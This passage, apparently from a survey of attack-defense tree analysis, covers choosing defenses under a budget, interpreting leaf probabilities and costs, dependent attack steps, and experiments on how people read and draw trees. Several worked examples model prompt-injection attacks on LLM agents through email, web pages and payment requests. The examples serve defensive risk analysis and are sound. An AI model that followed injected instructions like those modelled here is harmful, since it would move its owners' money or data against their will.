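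Fila and Wideł ran OSEAD with three budgets and two goals. The spending column here adds up their prices for the chosen defenses:

| Budget | Goal | Defenses chosen | Spending | Cheapest remaining attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €20,000 | Stop the most attacks | Authentication for meter changes, background checks | €13,920 | €0 |
| €20,000 | Raise the attacker's cost | Less staff information online, control of discarded documents, background checks | €19,520 | €14 |
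| €30,000 | Stop the most attacks | Authentication for meter changes, background checks, less staff information online | €23,520 | €0 |
| €30,000 | Raise the attacker's cost | The €19,520 set, plus warnings to staff about social engineering | €21,020 | €14 |
| €40,000 | Either | Authentication for meter changes, less staff information online, control of discarded documents, background checks | €33,120 | None |

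The €14 is the price of making an optical probe at home. The company would spend €19,520 to make the attack €14 more expensive, and raising the attack's cost further would take at least €33,120. The €19,520 and €33,120 packages, along with doing nothing, make up the Pareto front for this tree. The €21,020 package isn't on it because it adds €1,500 of staff warnings that leave the attacker's cost at €14. The solver could still choose that package because it maximized the attack cost within the budget without rewarding unspent money.

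The company gets a very different result if it counts the attacks each package stops. The €13,920 package stops 29 of the 33 attacks and the €23,520 package stops 31. Yet both leave an attack that costs the student nothing. He searches the company's rubbish for information about its staff and coerces a technician into changing the meter. Fila and Wideł put that attack's chance of success at only 6%.

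The probabilities reverse one of the comparisons. After the €21,020 package, the student can buy a probe for €71.20 and succeed with a probability of 0.64. After the €13,920 package, the attack most likely to succeed is bribing a technician for €500, with a probability of 0.41. The company would pay €7,100 more and leave itself open to an attack that is more likely to succeed. At least with these values, a company that wants to make the attack less likely to succeed shouldn't choose its defenses by the attacker's cost.

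### What the attacker can get for the money

A buyer who looks only at the cheapest attack may also miss what a better-funded attacker could do. In *Pareto Efficient Solutions of Attack-Defence Trees*, Aslanyan and Nielson (2015) calculate a Pareto front of the attacker's probability of success against the attacker's cost. In their example, an attacker can bribe, threaten, blackmail or trick an insider into removing the radio tags from goods in a warehouse.

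With Aslanyan and Nielson's illustrative values, blackmail alone costs 150 and succeeds with probability 0.7. Adding threats raises the cost to 310 and the probability to 0.91. An attacker who pays for everything in the tree spends 695 and reaches 0.97, so the last 385 adds 0.06. A defender could use this Pareto front to see how much protection remains against an attacker with a known budget. It doesn't show which defenses to buy, because Aslanyan and Nielson set all the defender's costs to zero, and the defender in the example uses every defense that helps.

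In *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees*, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2023) calculate how much damage an attacker can do within a cost budget. The general problem is NP-complete, so they use integer programming for trees with shared steps and a faster bottom-up method for trees without them. This version suits agents that hold several permissions, because the cheapest attack may be a nuisance and a slightly more expensive one may empty an account. To decide which defenses to buy, the analyst would have to recalculate either front for each package of defenses.

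### Speed tests on random trees

Kordy and Wideł tested their program on randomly generated trees, with a budget of half the total cost of all the defenses. A tree of 500 nodes took less than a second, but one of 28 nodes took more than 20 minutes because it contained 8,191 attacks, compared with 23 in the larger tree. The solver ran for more than an hour on a tree of 100 nodes. The number of nodes is therefore a poor predictor of running time. OSEAD solved each of the problems on the power-meter tree within a second.

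These results don't show whether the method leads to better purchases. Random trees can test running time, but they don't represent real systems where a defender's choice could turn out well or badly. Even the power-meter study doesn't compare its packages with what an experienced security manager would have bought, or check whether meter fraud fell afterward.

### When a defense works only some of the time

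The server example, like Kordy and Wideł's program, assumes that a defense works completely or not at all. Withdrawing an agent's permission to send email comes close to this, as long as no other tool can send messages, but a filter for injected instructions does not. Suppose a filter stops 99 of every 100 attempts and each attempt costs the attacker $1. If the attempts are independent, a success costs the attacker about $100 on average. In an all-or-nothing tree, the analyst has to enter either $1, which treats the filter as useless, or infinity, which treats it as perfect.

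Several models allow for partial protection. Aslanyan and Nielson give every action one probability of success if the player carries it out and another if the player doesn't. In their warehouse example, staff resist tricks with a probability of 0.4 if they are trained and 0.1 if they aren't. Attack-countermeasure trees separate detecting an attack from mitigating it, so an alarm that nobody answers doesn't count as protection. *A Defender-Attacker-Defender Model for Optimizing the Resilience of Hospital Networks to Cyberattacks* (2026) includes several levels of each control at different prices, and the defender picks at most one level of each. The defender can also spend part of the budget on backup capacity and cooperation agreements between hospitals, which don't block the attacker.

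*Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) models controls as delaying the attacker. The attacker sees which attempts have failed before choosing which control to try next, and gains less from a later success. This seems closer to how someone would attack an agent, by rewording an injection after each refusal.

### An attacker who knows everything

The Pareto front also assumes that the attacker sees every defense and chooses the best reply, which is cautious from a buyer's point of view. An attacker who doesn't know about the firewall may waste money on it, but can't succeed for less than the cheapest attack that works. Assuming a less capable attacker is riskier, and *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* warns that relying on rules of thumb for the attacker's behavior can badly hurt either side.

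Under the cautious assumption, defenses that mislead the attacker, such as a decoy server, get no credit. *Graph models for Cybersecurity* describes an extension with separate nodes for deception. Another simplification is that each side chooses only once, with the defender going first. In *Quantitative Verification and Synthesis of Attack-Defence Scenarios*, Aslanyan, Nielson and Parker add the order of actions and explicit dependencies between them, so what one player does can depend on what has already happened.

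### Prices that don't add up, and branches nobody drew

Adding up the prices of defenses gives the right total if no two defenses share an expense. If two defenses need the same logging system, the analyst should enter it as a shared leaf that both require, so that the decision diagram counts it once. Inconvenience is harder to price. In the security-games model, the defender weighs delay to attackers against the burden on legitimate users, and an agent that asks its owner to approve every action would impose a heavy burden.

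A missing branch can make the whole front wrong. Suppose the $60 cleaner has a route that the locked room doesn't block. The cheapest attack then costs $60 whichever of the eight packages the defender buys, so the only point left on the front is spending nothing. A defender working from the tree without that branch would pay $500 for the key and the firewall, expecting to raise the cost of the cheapest attack to $280.

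## What a probability or a cost on an attack step means

A leaf marked 0.2 means little until the analyst states which event has a 20% chance of happening. The number could be the probability that one attempt succeeds, that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds, or that the step happens at some point this year. The rules for combining values can be applied to any of these, so an analyst can mix them up without the calculation showing an error.

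### The same two numbers, four answers

Suppose an agent can make payments but asks its owner to approve each one. To steal money, an attacker needs the model to follow a planted instruction and the owner to approve the payment without noticing anything wrong. This example uses invented probabilities of 0.2 per attempt for the first step and 0.1 for the second.

| What the attacker does | Value at the root |
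|---|---|
| Tries once | 0.02 |
| Tries 50 times, and both steps must succeed in the same try | 0.636 |
| Tries each step 50 times, and a success at either step lasts | 0.995 |
| Has a 5% chance of targeting this owner in a given year, and then tries 50 times as in the second row | 0.032 |

The second row is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, which assumes that the attempts are independent. The third row converts each leaf to the probability of succeeding at least once in 50 tries, then multiplies these probabilities. This is wrong for the payment, because the owner's carelessness only helps the attacker if it coincides with a fraudulent request. The same method would be right for guessing two passwords, since the attacker still knows the first one while working on the second. The analyst therefore has to decide at which node to count the repetitions.

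If an attacker can make unlimited independent attempts, each with the same chance of success above zero, the overall chance of success approaches certainty. A leaf probability of 0.2 that assumes unlimited attempts therefore has to describe something other than the success rate of each attempt, such as a 20% chance that the system has a weakness the attacker can find at all.

Kordy and colleagues list the probability of success and the probability of occurrence as separate notions. Budde and Stoelinga label each leaf with the probability that the step occurs. In their example, an attacker can get a PIN by stealing a notebook, with probability 0.07, or by breaking the encryption in two steps, with probabilities 0.95 and 0.01. The root's value is the larger of 0.07 and 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, as if the attacker picks the better option. But the probability that a theft occurs already includes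 an estimate of whether anyone will attempt it, so the probability of success if attempted fits this rule better.

Professionals also make mistakes with repeated attacks. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of bioterrorism with a 17-stage probability tree. A National Research Council committee reviewed the assessment in *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* (2008) and checked the formula for the expected number of attacks when one success can lead to another. If each further attack succeeds with probability 0.9 and the series ends at the first failure, the expected number is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The department's formula gave 1.25, and its corrected version gave 91. The committee also doubted that the probability would stay at 0.9, since a first attack would change everyone's behavior. Likewise,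 an agent's owner who notices 20 failed injections may block the sender before the 21st.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

The bottom-up calculation of probabilities assumes that the leaves are independent, which Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer call unrealistic in *A Probabilistic Framework for Security Scenarios with Dependent Actions* (2014). They keep the tree and add a Bayesian network over its leaves. An arrow from one event to another means that the second depends on the first. Each event has a table with its probability for every combination of outcomes of the events that point to it. The analyst uses the tree to find which combinations of steps amount to a successful attack, then adds up their probabilities from the network.

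In the paper's example, an attacker sends a virus by email or on a USB stick and needs it to run on the victim's computer. The defender may install an antivirus program and run it, and the attacker may disable it with a fake one. The defender's antivirus program runs with probability 0.9 if it has been installed and never otherwise. The virus runs with probability 0.9 if both the email and the USB stick arrive, but only 0.2 if the email arrives alone.

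Kordy and colleagues' tables contain enough data to calculate both their result and the ordinary bottom-up one, though they don't compare the two. The second row below keeps each leaf's overall probability from the first row but treats the leaves as independent.

| | Attack succeeds without antivirus | Attack succeeds with antivirus | Benefit of antivirus |
|---|---|---|---|
| With dependence | 0.472 | 0.292 | 0.180 |
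| Assuming independence | 0.392 | 0.303 | 0.089 |

The two results with antivirus are close only because two errors nearly cancel. Assuming independence underestimates the antivirus program's effect, because the calculation multiplies the 0.6 chance that the defender installs it by the 0.54 chance that it runs, and the 0.54 already accounts for installation. The assumption also underestimates the attack, because a virus is more likely to run once it has arrived. An analyst who checked only the root would notice little error, but the calculated benefit of the defense is half what it should be.

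In this example, the network needs 12 numbers, while independent leaves would need six. A step that depends on ten others would need a table with 1,024 rows. Kordy and colleagues filled in their tables by intuition and left better estimates to other research. Computing the result was easier than estimating the inputs. Their faster algorithm took 0.031 seconds, compared with 3.4 seconds for adding up every combination.

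Analysts can also turn the entire tree into a Bayesian network. As *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) explains, an AND gate then becomes a table that gives a probability of 1 when all the gate's children have happened and 0 otherwise. Kordy and colleagues prefer to keep the tree and the network separate, because a network that covers only the leaves is much smaller.

### One model behind many leaves

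Attack steps against an agent have a source of dependence, since the same language model reads the email, the web page and the calendar entry. Suppose an email injection and a web page injection each work with probability 0.2. If they are independent, both work with probability 0.04 and at least one works with probability 0.36.

Now suppose that 0.2 is an average over two cases that the analyst can't tell apart. There is a 20% chance that the model is weak against this style of injection and follows 90% of the attempts. Otherwise it follows 2.5%. Each leaf still has the value 0.2, but the probability that both injections work is about 0.16, and the probability that at least one works is about 0.24. Assuming independence understates the probability of an attack that needs both injections by a factor of about four, and overstates the probability of an attack that needs only one by about 50%.

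An analyst who knows nothing about how two leaves depend on each other can still calculate limits. If each leaf has a 0.2 probability of success, the probability that both succeed is between 0 and 0.2, and the probability that at least one succeeds is between 0.2 and 0.4.

A Bayesian network could include the model's weakness as an extra event with an arrow to every injection leaf. Filling in the network's probability tables would require tests that try several kinds of injection on the same model and record which ones succeed together. Separate success rates for email and web pages don't contain that information. Defenses can share the weakness too. If the company uses the same model to screen incoming text, an injection that gets past the screen may be more likely to work on the agent. When the company switches to a new version of the model, every injection leaf may need a new value.

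### An attacker who looks before choosing

More data could show how steps depend on one another. Assigning a probability to an attacker's decision is harder when the attacker can look at the defenses first.

The bioterrorism assessment treated terrorists' decisions as chance events. Experts estimated how likely terrorists were to choose each kind of target and each of 28 pathogens, much as an engineer estimates how likely a valve is to fail. The National Academies committee that reviewed the assessment objected that these estimates didn't depend on how much damage an attack would do. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), written entirely by members of that committee, applies the method to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Experts would have given a small probability to the choice of the World Trade Center and another to the use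 of planes. Multiplying the two would have made the risk look insignificant, but the attackers chose the plan that suited their goals. According to the National Academies summary, the committee wanted the analysis to calculate the probability of an adversary's choice instead of taking it as an input.

*Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) makes a similar objection to that formula, which US agencies used to set priorities for protecting infrastructure. The formula ignores correlations among its three factors, and the resulting scores can't show how best to divide a budget. Cox recommends a two-level calculation in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible set of defenses, then chooses a set.

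Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show with an invented example that good probabilities can still lead to a bad purchase. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and the attacker can afford only one. A success kills a million people if the target is undefended. The defender can cut that to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for both. Attack B looks like the one to defend against. But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether an attack will work. The expected deaths, calculated from Brown and Cox's figures, are:

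| What the attacker can test in advance | Defend heavily against B | Defend lightly against both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attack | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| B only | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both (choosing A if both would work) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the middle row, the attacker uses B if the test shows it will work and otherwise uses A, which the heavy defense of B leaves open. The success probabilities are the same in every row, but the better purchase depends on which row applies. For a defender who doesn't know which one does, Brown and Cox recommend the choice with the smallest worst-case loss, which here is the light defense of both.

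An attacker may be able to rent the same model and test injections in private, so the lower rows seem closer to an agent owner's position.

Ezell and colleagues, whom Brown and Cox criticize, argue that every probability depends on what the assessor knows, whether it concerns an attacker or a machine. The error in the example comes from leaving out the attacker's test, not from using probability, since all three rows use it. Brown and Cox themselves accept that an analyst can model what the attacker may learn.

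For attack trees, the objection is strongest against leaves that include the attacker's decision, such as "someone targets the mail tool this year". It is weaker against leaves that give only the probability that an attempted step succeeds. Taking the cheapest or most likely branch of a tree already calculates the attacker's choice. Comparing packages of defenses by the cheapest attack each one leaves open is the kind of two-level calculation Cox recommends.

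### Attackers who weigh profit and effort

*Rational Choice of Security Measures Via Multi-parameter Attack Trees* (Buldas, Laud and colleagues, 2006) had already included the attacker's decision in the tree. The attacker compares the expected gain with the costs and expected penalties, and attacks only if the attack is profitable. Suppose the payment fraud is worth $1,000, succeeds with probability 0.02 and costs $5 per attempt, with no risk of punishment. The attacker makes an average of $15 per attempt. A defense that halves the probability still leaves an average profit of $5, so the attacks continue. If a defense cuts the probability to 0.004, the attacker loses an average of $1 per attempt and has no reason to try.

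Jürgenson and Willemson developed this approach further. According to Kordy and colleagues, in one version they ordered the leaves so that the attacker's expected outcome was easier to compute. These models address the complaint about fixed attack probabilities, but they require the defender to know what the attacker would gain and which penalties the attacker fears. They also fit a thief better than an attacker who wants revenge or attention.

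The probability of success may itself depend on who is attacking. Brown and Cox illustrate this with invented records of past attacks:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Attack B works better than attack A for both groups. A's overall success rate in the bottom row is four times as high only because the elite attackers nearly always chose A. If a defender relies on that row and strengthens the protection against A, the elite may switch to B and succeed more often than before. Red teaming results could mislead in the same way if the most skilled testers all worked on one type of attack.

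One remedy is to record the strength of a control separately from how much the attacker invests in defeating it. In *Calculating Adversarial Risk from Attack Trees* (2014), Pieters and Davarynejad replace the single probability on a leaf with a function that gives the chance of success at each level of investment. Against a stronger control, the attacker must invest more for the same chance. The analyst can then ask how an attacker would best divide a given budget among the steps. This requires more testing, because a success rate measured at one level of investment gives only one point on the curve.

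### What the second attack costs

Costs are similarly ambiguous, because much of the work in an attack may happen only once. Suppose an attacker spends $2,000 developing an injection that works with probability 0.02, and each attempt then costs five cents. If the attempts are independent, each success takes 50 attempts on average, which cost $2.50. The expected total cost of k successes is $2,000 + $2.50k.

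| | One success | 1,000 successes |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | $2,002.50 | $4,500 |
| A filter that halves the chance of success | $2,005 | $7,000 |
| No filter, but the attacker must redevelop the injection for each victim | $2,002.50 | $2,002,500 |

The filter adds almost nothing to the cost of attacking a single victim, but it raises the cost of the mass attack by more than half. A defense that prevents reuse, perhaps by making each company's agent different enough that an injection written for one doesn't work on another, would do far more against mass attacks but wouldn't protect the first victim. So an analyst who writes one cost on the leaf has to specify how many victims the attacker is targeting. A single company may put $2,000 on its leaf even though an attacker who already has the injection would pay only $2.50.

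Reusing a tool also affects the cost within one attack. Kordy and colleagues give the insider's two steps in the server example costs of €100 and €200. If the insider can't reuse tools, the AND gate adds these to get €300. If one tool serves for both steps, the gate should take the larger value, €200.

Automation makes each attempt cheaper, and if attempts are cheap enough, even an attack that rarely succeeds is profitable. The average cost per success is the cost of an attempt divided by its probability of success, so an attempt that costs a tenth of a cent and works once in 10,000 tries comes to $10 per success. This assumes that nobody limits the number of attempts. If a defender closes each account after five failures, the attacker needs a new account for every five failed attempts, and the accounts may cost more than the attempts.

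### When nobody knows the value

When an event is clear but its value is uncertain, the simplest remedy is to give a range. If the tree includes defenses, the analyst must combine the attacker's low values with the defender's high ones to find the lowest probability of a successful attack, and do the reverse to find the highest. Ranges show the uncertainty, but they widen quickly when many leaves are uncertain.

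A fuzzy number adds a most plausible value to the range. If the credentials cost about $50 (possibly $20 to $450) and the internal connection costs about $100 (possibly $80 to $120), the insider attack costs about $150 (possibly $100 to $570). This suits an expert who is comfortable saying "about $50" but not stating odds. It doesn't make the estimate more accurate. The National Academies summary reports that the bioterrorism committee considered whether the assessment needed alternatives such as fuzzy logic and concluded that probability theory is enough.

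Putting a probability distribution around each probability does not always help either. The Department of Homeland Security had asked its experts for such distributions, and the committee proved that using only the average of each one would have given the same distribution of consequences (National Academies give the derivation). The proof applies when each uncertain probability enters the calculation as a simple weight. It does not apply to the two injections against one model, because the same uncertainty affects both leaves. Multiplying the average of 0.2 by itself gives 0.04 instead of 0.16.

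An analyst may lack values for the leaves of a tree but know the value for the branch above them. A bank may know how many of its customers lost money to fraud but not how each thief got in. *Attribute evaluation on attack trees with incomplete information* (Buldas, Gadyatskaya and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that lets the analyst enter values at any node and add other known relations between steps. A constraint solver then looks for leaf values that fit. If the data contradict each other, it finds an approximate solution.

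Suppose records show that injections through email or web pages succeed against 30% of a company's agents in a year, and assume the two routes are independent. If the web route has a probability of 0.1, the email route must have 1 − 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.22. If neither probability is known, many pairs fit. If an expert adds that email is twice as likely to succeed as the web, only one pair remains, about 0.22 and 0.11. This method doesn't work for a new agent with no records. If some of the recorded attacks came through calendar invitations, the method will wrongly attribute them to email and the web.

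Whether an uncertain value is good enough depends on the decision. Brown and Cox point out that information has no value if it can't change what anyone does. In their example, attack A has a 0.3 chance of success and attack B has a 0.6 chance. Research could move A's chance to 0.25 or 0.35 and B's to 0.4 or 0.8, but the attacker would still choose B. Similarly, the payment fraud gains $1,000 and costs $5 per attempt, so it is profitable whenever the chance of success is above 0.005. An analyst who knows only that the chance lies between 0.01 and 0.05 can expect a profit-seeking attacker to try.

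## Experiments on reading, building and scoring trees

All the calculations so far depend on a tree someone drew and values someone supplied. Researchers have tested how well people read and draw attack trees, mostly with students. People who like attack trees may still misread them, and those who read them correctly may find no more attacks than they would with another method. Two people who both find many attacks may also draw different trees of the same system.

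### Reading a tree after one lesson

*A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (Schiele and Gadyatskaya, 2025) reports a study of 102 students at Leiden University. Fifty-three studied computer science and had about three years of programming experience. The other 49 mostly studied law, governance or public policy and had about two and a half months of it. Both groups heard the same 90-minute lecture. They could then take an online quiz about ready-made attack-defense trees, and they had four weeks to draw three trees of their own as graded homework.

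These are the average shares of correct answers on the questions that tested understanding:

| Topic | Limited technical background | Computer science |
|---|---|---|
| Root nodes | 91% | 89% |
| Defense nodes | 51% | 61% |
| Leaf nodes | 40% | 70% |
| Attack vectors | 34% | 45% |
| Levels of abstraction | 26% | 37% |

Only the difference on leaf nodes was statistically significant. Schiele and Gadyatskaya conclude that technical background doesn't affect how well people use attack-defense trees, and that both groups use them effectively. The table supports the first conclusion better than the second, because even the computer science students got most of the questions on attack vectors and levels of abstraction wrong. There were only two questions on each of those topics, so the percentages are rough.

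The result for leaves matters most to anyone who wants to calculate with a tree, because the values go on the leaves. One source of error may be that a step with only a countermeasure below it, like the outsider attack in the server tree, still counts as a leaf.

Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the understandability and user acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees*, got higher scores with different questions. Their first experiment took place online with 25 people, mostly computer science students and researchers. They repeated it on paper in a classroom in Florence with 49 people, nearly all computer engineering students, and excluded two of them from the analysis. The average scores were:

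| Task | Online | On paper |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false statements about abstract pieces of trees | 78% | 81% |
| Yes-or-no questions about familiar attacks | 91% | 92% |
| Adding to a tree or changing it | 61% | 75% |

The familiar attacks were on a bank account, a safe and a house. Broccia and colleagues counted anything significantly above 60% as sufficient, following the grading standard in Italian universities. That threshold is low for the first two tasks, because someone who guesses every answer will get about half right.

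Guessing helps much less when the task is to change a tree, which is also closer to what an analyst does. The online group's average on that task wasn't significantly above 60%, and individual scores ranged from zero to perfect. The classroom group, which worked on paper, did better. Broccia and colleagues suspect that paper was easier to use, because some online participants complained about the diagram editor. But the classroom group also knew more about similar notations, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

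### Liking it

Participants liked attack-defense trees. In the two experiments by Broccia and colleagues, the median ratings out of 5 were 4.25 and 4.63 for ease of use, and 4 and 4.14 for usefulness. In Leiden, 77 of 88 students agreed that the trees were useful for communicating about attacks.

Schiele and Gadyatskaya showed their students four trees of increasing complexity and asked whether each was easy to understand. The average answer fell from between "agree" and "strongly agree" for the first tree to close to neutral for the fourth. The students also split almost evenly on whether they preferred a tree they had drawn themselves to a written description of the same attack.

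Ratings like these aren't a good substitute for testing what people can do. In the online experiment, people who scored higher overall also found the notation easier to use, but the classroom experiment didn't show this relationship. In both experiments, people who were better at changing trees tended to find them more useful, though the evidence was weak in the second. In Leiden, the ratings were part of graded coursework. The researchers told students that their opinions wouldn't affect their grades, but some may have wanted to please the graders anyway.

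### Finding more threats

In 2009, Opdahl and Sindre compared attack trees with misuse cases, which add what an attacker might do to the diagrams software designers draw of what users do with a system. According to Schiele and Gadyatskaya, the 63 participants did better with attack trees, although their opinions of the two methods were similar.

In *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting*, Karpati, Redda and colleagues (2014) repeated the comparison with practitioners at their workplaces. Like the students in two earlier experiments, the practitioners tended to find more threats with attack trees. But they found more threats from earlier stages of development with misuse cases, so Karpati and colleagues recommend using both. A team that draws only attack trees of a running agent might likewise miss the threat of someone tampering with a tool before the company installs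 it.

This is the best evidence that attack trees help people think of attacks, and some of the participants do such work for a living. It still doesn't show how many attacks they missed. Suppose a system has 40 serious weaknesses, and a team finds 12 with attack trees and 8 with misuse cases. The team finds 50% more with attack trees, but the resulting checklist still leaves out 28. Some experiments have looked at omissions with another method, STRIDE, in which analysts work through six types of threat. In one described by Schiele and Gadyatskaya, the threats that computer science students found were largely correct, but they missed many others.

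Drawing a diagram doesn't guarantee an advantage, either. *An Experimental Comparison of Two Risk-Based Security Methods* (2013) reports that people found more threats with CORAS, a visual method, than with a textual one, but the textual method was slightly better for working out security requirements. CORAS diagrams have separate symbols for threat sources, vulnerabilities, incidents and assets. Broccia and colleagues describe other experiments, by largely the same team, in which CORAS and a textual method for air traffic control were equally effective at identifying threats.

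### Trees against other diagrams

*Empirical assessment of the perception of graphical threat model acceptability* (Schiele and Gadyatskaya, 2025) compared attack-defense trees with CORAS and attack graphs. An attack graph shows the states a system can be in and the actions that lead from one state to the next. The participants were 38 students with little technical background. Each student used a different notation for each of three real incidents: a financial attack on the bank Revolut, a leak of personal data from the genetic testing company 23andMe, and a breach of accounts at the storage company Dropbox.

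The researchers graded whether the diagrams followed the construction rules and how well students had analyzed and communicated the attack in them. The three notations were equivalent for analysis and communication, and in the time students spent on them. Students made more construction errors with attack graphs than with CORAS, and rated attack graphs as less useful than either alternative. Some had apparently confused attack graphs with attack-defense trees and drew both badly.

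This is weak evidence against attack graphs, because most students used special drawing programs for the trees and for CORAS, while Schiele and Gadyatskaya couldn't find a convenient one for attack graphs. Software usually generates attack graphs anyway, and the paper cites an experiment by Katsikeas and colleagues in which computer-generated graphs worked better than those drawn by experts. It also cites an experiment by Lallie and colleagues in which attack graphs were more effective than fault trees.

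The students had three news articles about each incident, so they had to organize an attack that had already happened. This is more like writing up an incident than testing a system for new attacks, so the experiment doesn't test whether any of the notations helps people discover attacks.

*SynAT* (2026) describes a program that builds attack trees from online discussions. Security analysts reviewed 121 of these trees for possible inclusion in Huawei's security knowledge base and rejected 19. Thirteen of those described attacks already in the knowledge base, and the analysts found the other six hard to understand. Nearly all the trees were therefore readable, but a tester can't judge from a tree's readability which attacks it omits.

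### Agreeing on the tree

In one homework task, Schiele and Gadyatskaya described an existing attack-defense tree in words and asked students to turn the description back into a tree. Of the 89 trees they received, 57 matched the original in their numbers of attack nodes, defense nodes, attack leaves, defense leaves, AND gates, OR gates and levels. Most of the others differed on only a few of these seven measures.

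That is a good result for transcription, but an analyst who starts with a real system has to decide what the branches are without a written description of them. The seven measures are also lenient, since two trees could match on all of them and still put the same steps under different gates.

For the last tree, the students chose their own scenarios. One of the researchers judged 58 of the 87 trees largely complete and five largely incomplete. Because the students didn't all analyze the same system, these trees can't show whether two people looking at the same system would draw the same attacks. Schiele and Gadyatskaya know of no established way to measure how far apart two attack trees are, so it is hard to say how much two analysts disagree. Disagreement also affects the numbers, since the analyst who draws more branches will report a higher chance that at least one attack succeeds.

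The researchers counted a node with more than one parent as a mistake, because the rules they taught don't allow it. But an analyst might naturally draw a shared step, such as the planted document in the earlier example, this way. A student who follows the rules has to draw the step twice and note that both copies are the same step to prevent double counting.

### Who took part, and what they had to read

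In the comparison of three notations, the students who agreed to take part finished the course with an average grade of 66%, compared with 45% for the other students. Participants in the earlier Leiden experiment also had higher grades than their classmates.

Students may still be reasonable substitutes for professionals in some tasks. The workplace experiment by Karpati and colleagues confirmed the main result of the student experiments. Meland, Bernsmed and colleagues tested bow-tie diagrams, which show the causes of an incident on one side and its consequences on the other. Their students covered most of the threats experts had identified and found some new ones. But the students concentrated on preventing incidents, while experienced professionals gave more weight to responding to them. If that difference carries over to attack-defense trees, we would learn more from student experiments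 about finding attacks than about choosing defenses.

The wording of the trees may matter more than who reads them. Lallie and colleagues found that people with a computer science background did clearly better with both attack graphs and fault trees. Schiele and Gadyatskaya suspect this was partly because some labels were fragments of technical code. They deliberately chose trees without specialist terms for their own quiz. A manager reading a tree about prompt injection and tool permissions is probably closer to Lallie's participants than to the quiz takers.

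The tasks were also small. Broccia and colleagues expected people to need about 40 minutes for all the pieces of trees in their test, whereas the power company's tree in the earlier budget example has 68 nodes. None of their tasks, and none of the three incidents in the later Leiden experiment, involved a language model agent.

### Calibration and agreement

These experiments tested the diagrams without the numbers. Schiele and Gadyatskaya used trees with no values on them. Broccia and colleagues left out tasks such as evaluating the cost of an attack, which they warn might have produced different results. A student who reads every gate correctly may still not know whether a leaf's value should be 0.02 or 0.2.

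Researchers can check people's estimates for calibration and agreement. An assessor is calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Assessors agree if they give the same value to the same step. If five experts all give each of 100 attacks a 20% chance of success and 45 succeed, the experts agree perfectly but are badly calibrated.

Calibrated assessors can also disagree. Suppose testers attack 100 agents once each, and half of the agents have a filter. The attacks succeed on 5 of the 50 agents with a filter and 25 of the 50 without one. Anna doesn't know which agents have the filter and gives every attack a 30% chance. Ben knows, and gives 10% to attacks on filtered agents and 50% to the rest. Both are calibrated, because attacks succeed as often as each of them predicts, but they disagree about every attack. Only Ben's estimates help someone decide whether to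 buy the filter.

Agreement is easier to test than calibration because it requires only several assessors and the same set of steps. Testing calibration requires records of the outcomes of many comparable attempts, which the owner of a new agent won't have. But assessors can reach agreement by talking to each other. Before rating the students' trees, Schiele and Gadyatskaya scored a sample separately, discussed the results and adjusted their criteria until they scored every tree in the next sample the same way. This is good practice for grading because it makes the criteria clear, but when assessors are estimating probabilities, the same process could leave both equally wrong.

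Disagreements about leaf probabilities grow at AND gates. If an attack requires three independent steps, and one assessor gives each step a probability of 0.1 while another gives each 0.2, their probabilities for the root are 0.001 and 0.008. A twofold difference at each leaf becomes an eightfold difference at the root.

### What a coarse scale hides

A common response is to ask assessors for less precise estimates, but this can hide disagreement. Suppose "medium" covers every probability from 0.1 to 0.5. An assessor who believes a step has a 0.12 chance of success and one who believes it has a 0.48 chance will both write "medium", although the second thinks success is four times as likely. On an attack with three such steps, their beliefs differ by a factor of 64. If the analyst then replaces "medium" with 0.3 to do the calculation, both assessors' ratings give the same result.

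The scale can also exaggerate disagreement. Two assessors who estimate 0.09 and 0.11 nearly agree, but one will write "low" and the other "medium".

Assessors are also more likely to agree by chance when there are fewer levels. Two people who choose at random among ten equally likely levels will agree 10% of the time, and with three levels they will agree 33% of the time. Raw agreement therefore makes ratings look more reliable than they are. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If two assessors agree on 60% of the leaves and chance would give 33%, kappa is (0.60 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.4.

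The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives scores to one decimal place, but it builds them from coarse judgments. For the exploitability score in version 3.1, assessors judge where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, which privileges the attacker needs, and whether a user has to do something. Each answer has a fixed weight, and the score is the product of the four weights and 8.22. Complexity can only be low (0.77) or high (0.44).

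In this example, three assessors of the same flaw agree that an attacker can exploit it over the internet without an account, but they disagree on the other two questions. The last column applies if they also agree that the damage is as bad as possible but stays within the flawed component.

| Assessor | Complexity | User has to act | Exploitability score | Overall severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
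| A | Low | No | 3.9 | 9.8 (critical) |
| B | Low | Yes | 2.8 | 8.8 (high) |
| C | High | Yes | 1.6 | 7.5 (high) |

B and C disagree about how hard the attack is, but both their scores are labeled "high". A and B disagree only about whether a user has to act, yet their scores get different labels. If a company's policy is to fix critical flaws within a week and high ones within a month, the answer about user action determines how long the flaw stays open.

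## Attack trees in industrial projects before agents

Using an attack tree at work requires drawing it for a real system and finding its values. Two teams have described in detail how they did this, one for a warehouse that tracks goods with radio tags and the other for a cash machine in a gas station.

### The warehouse

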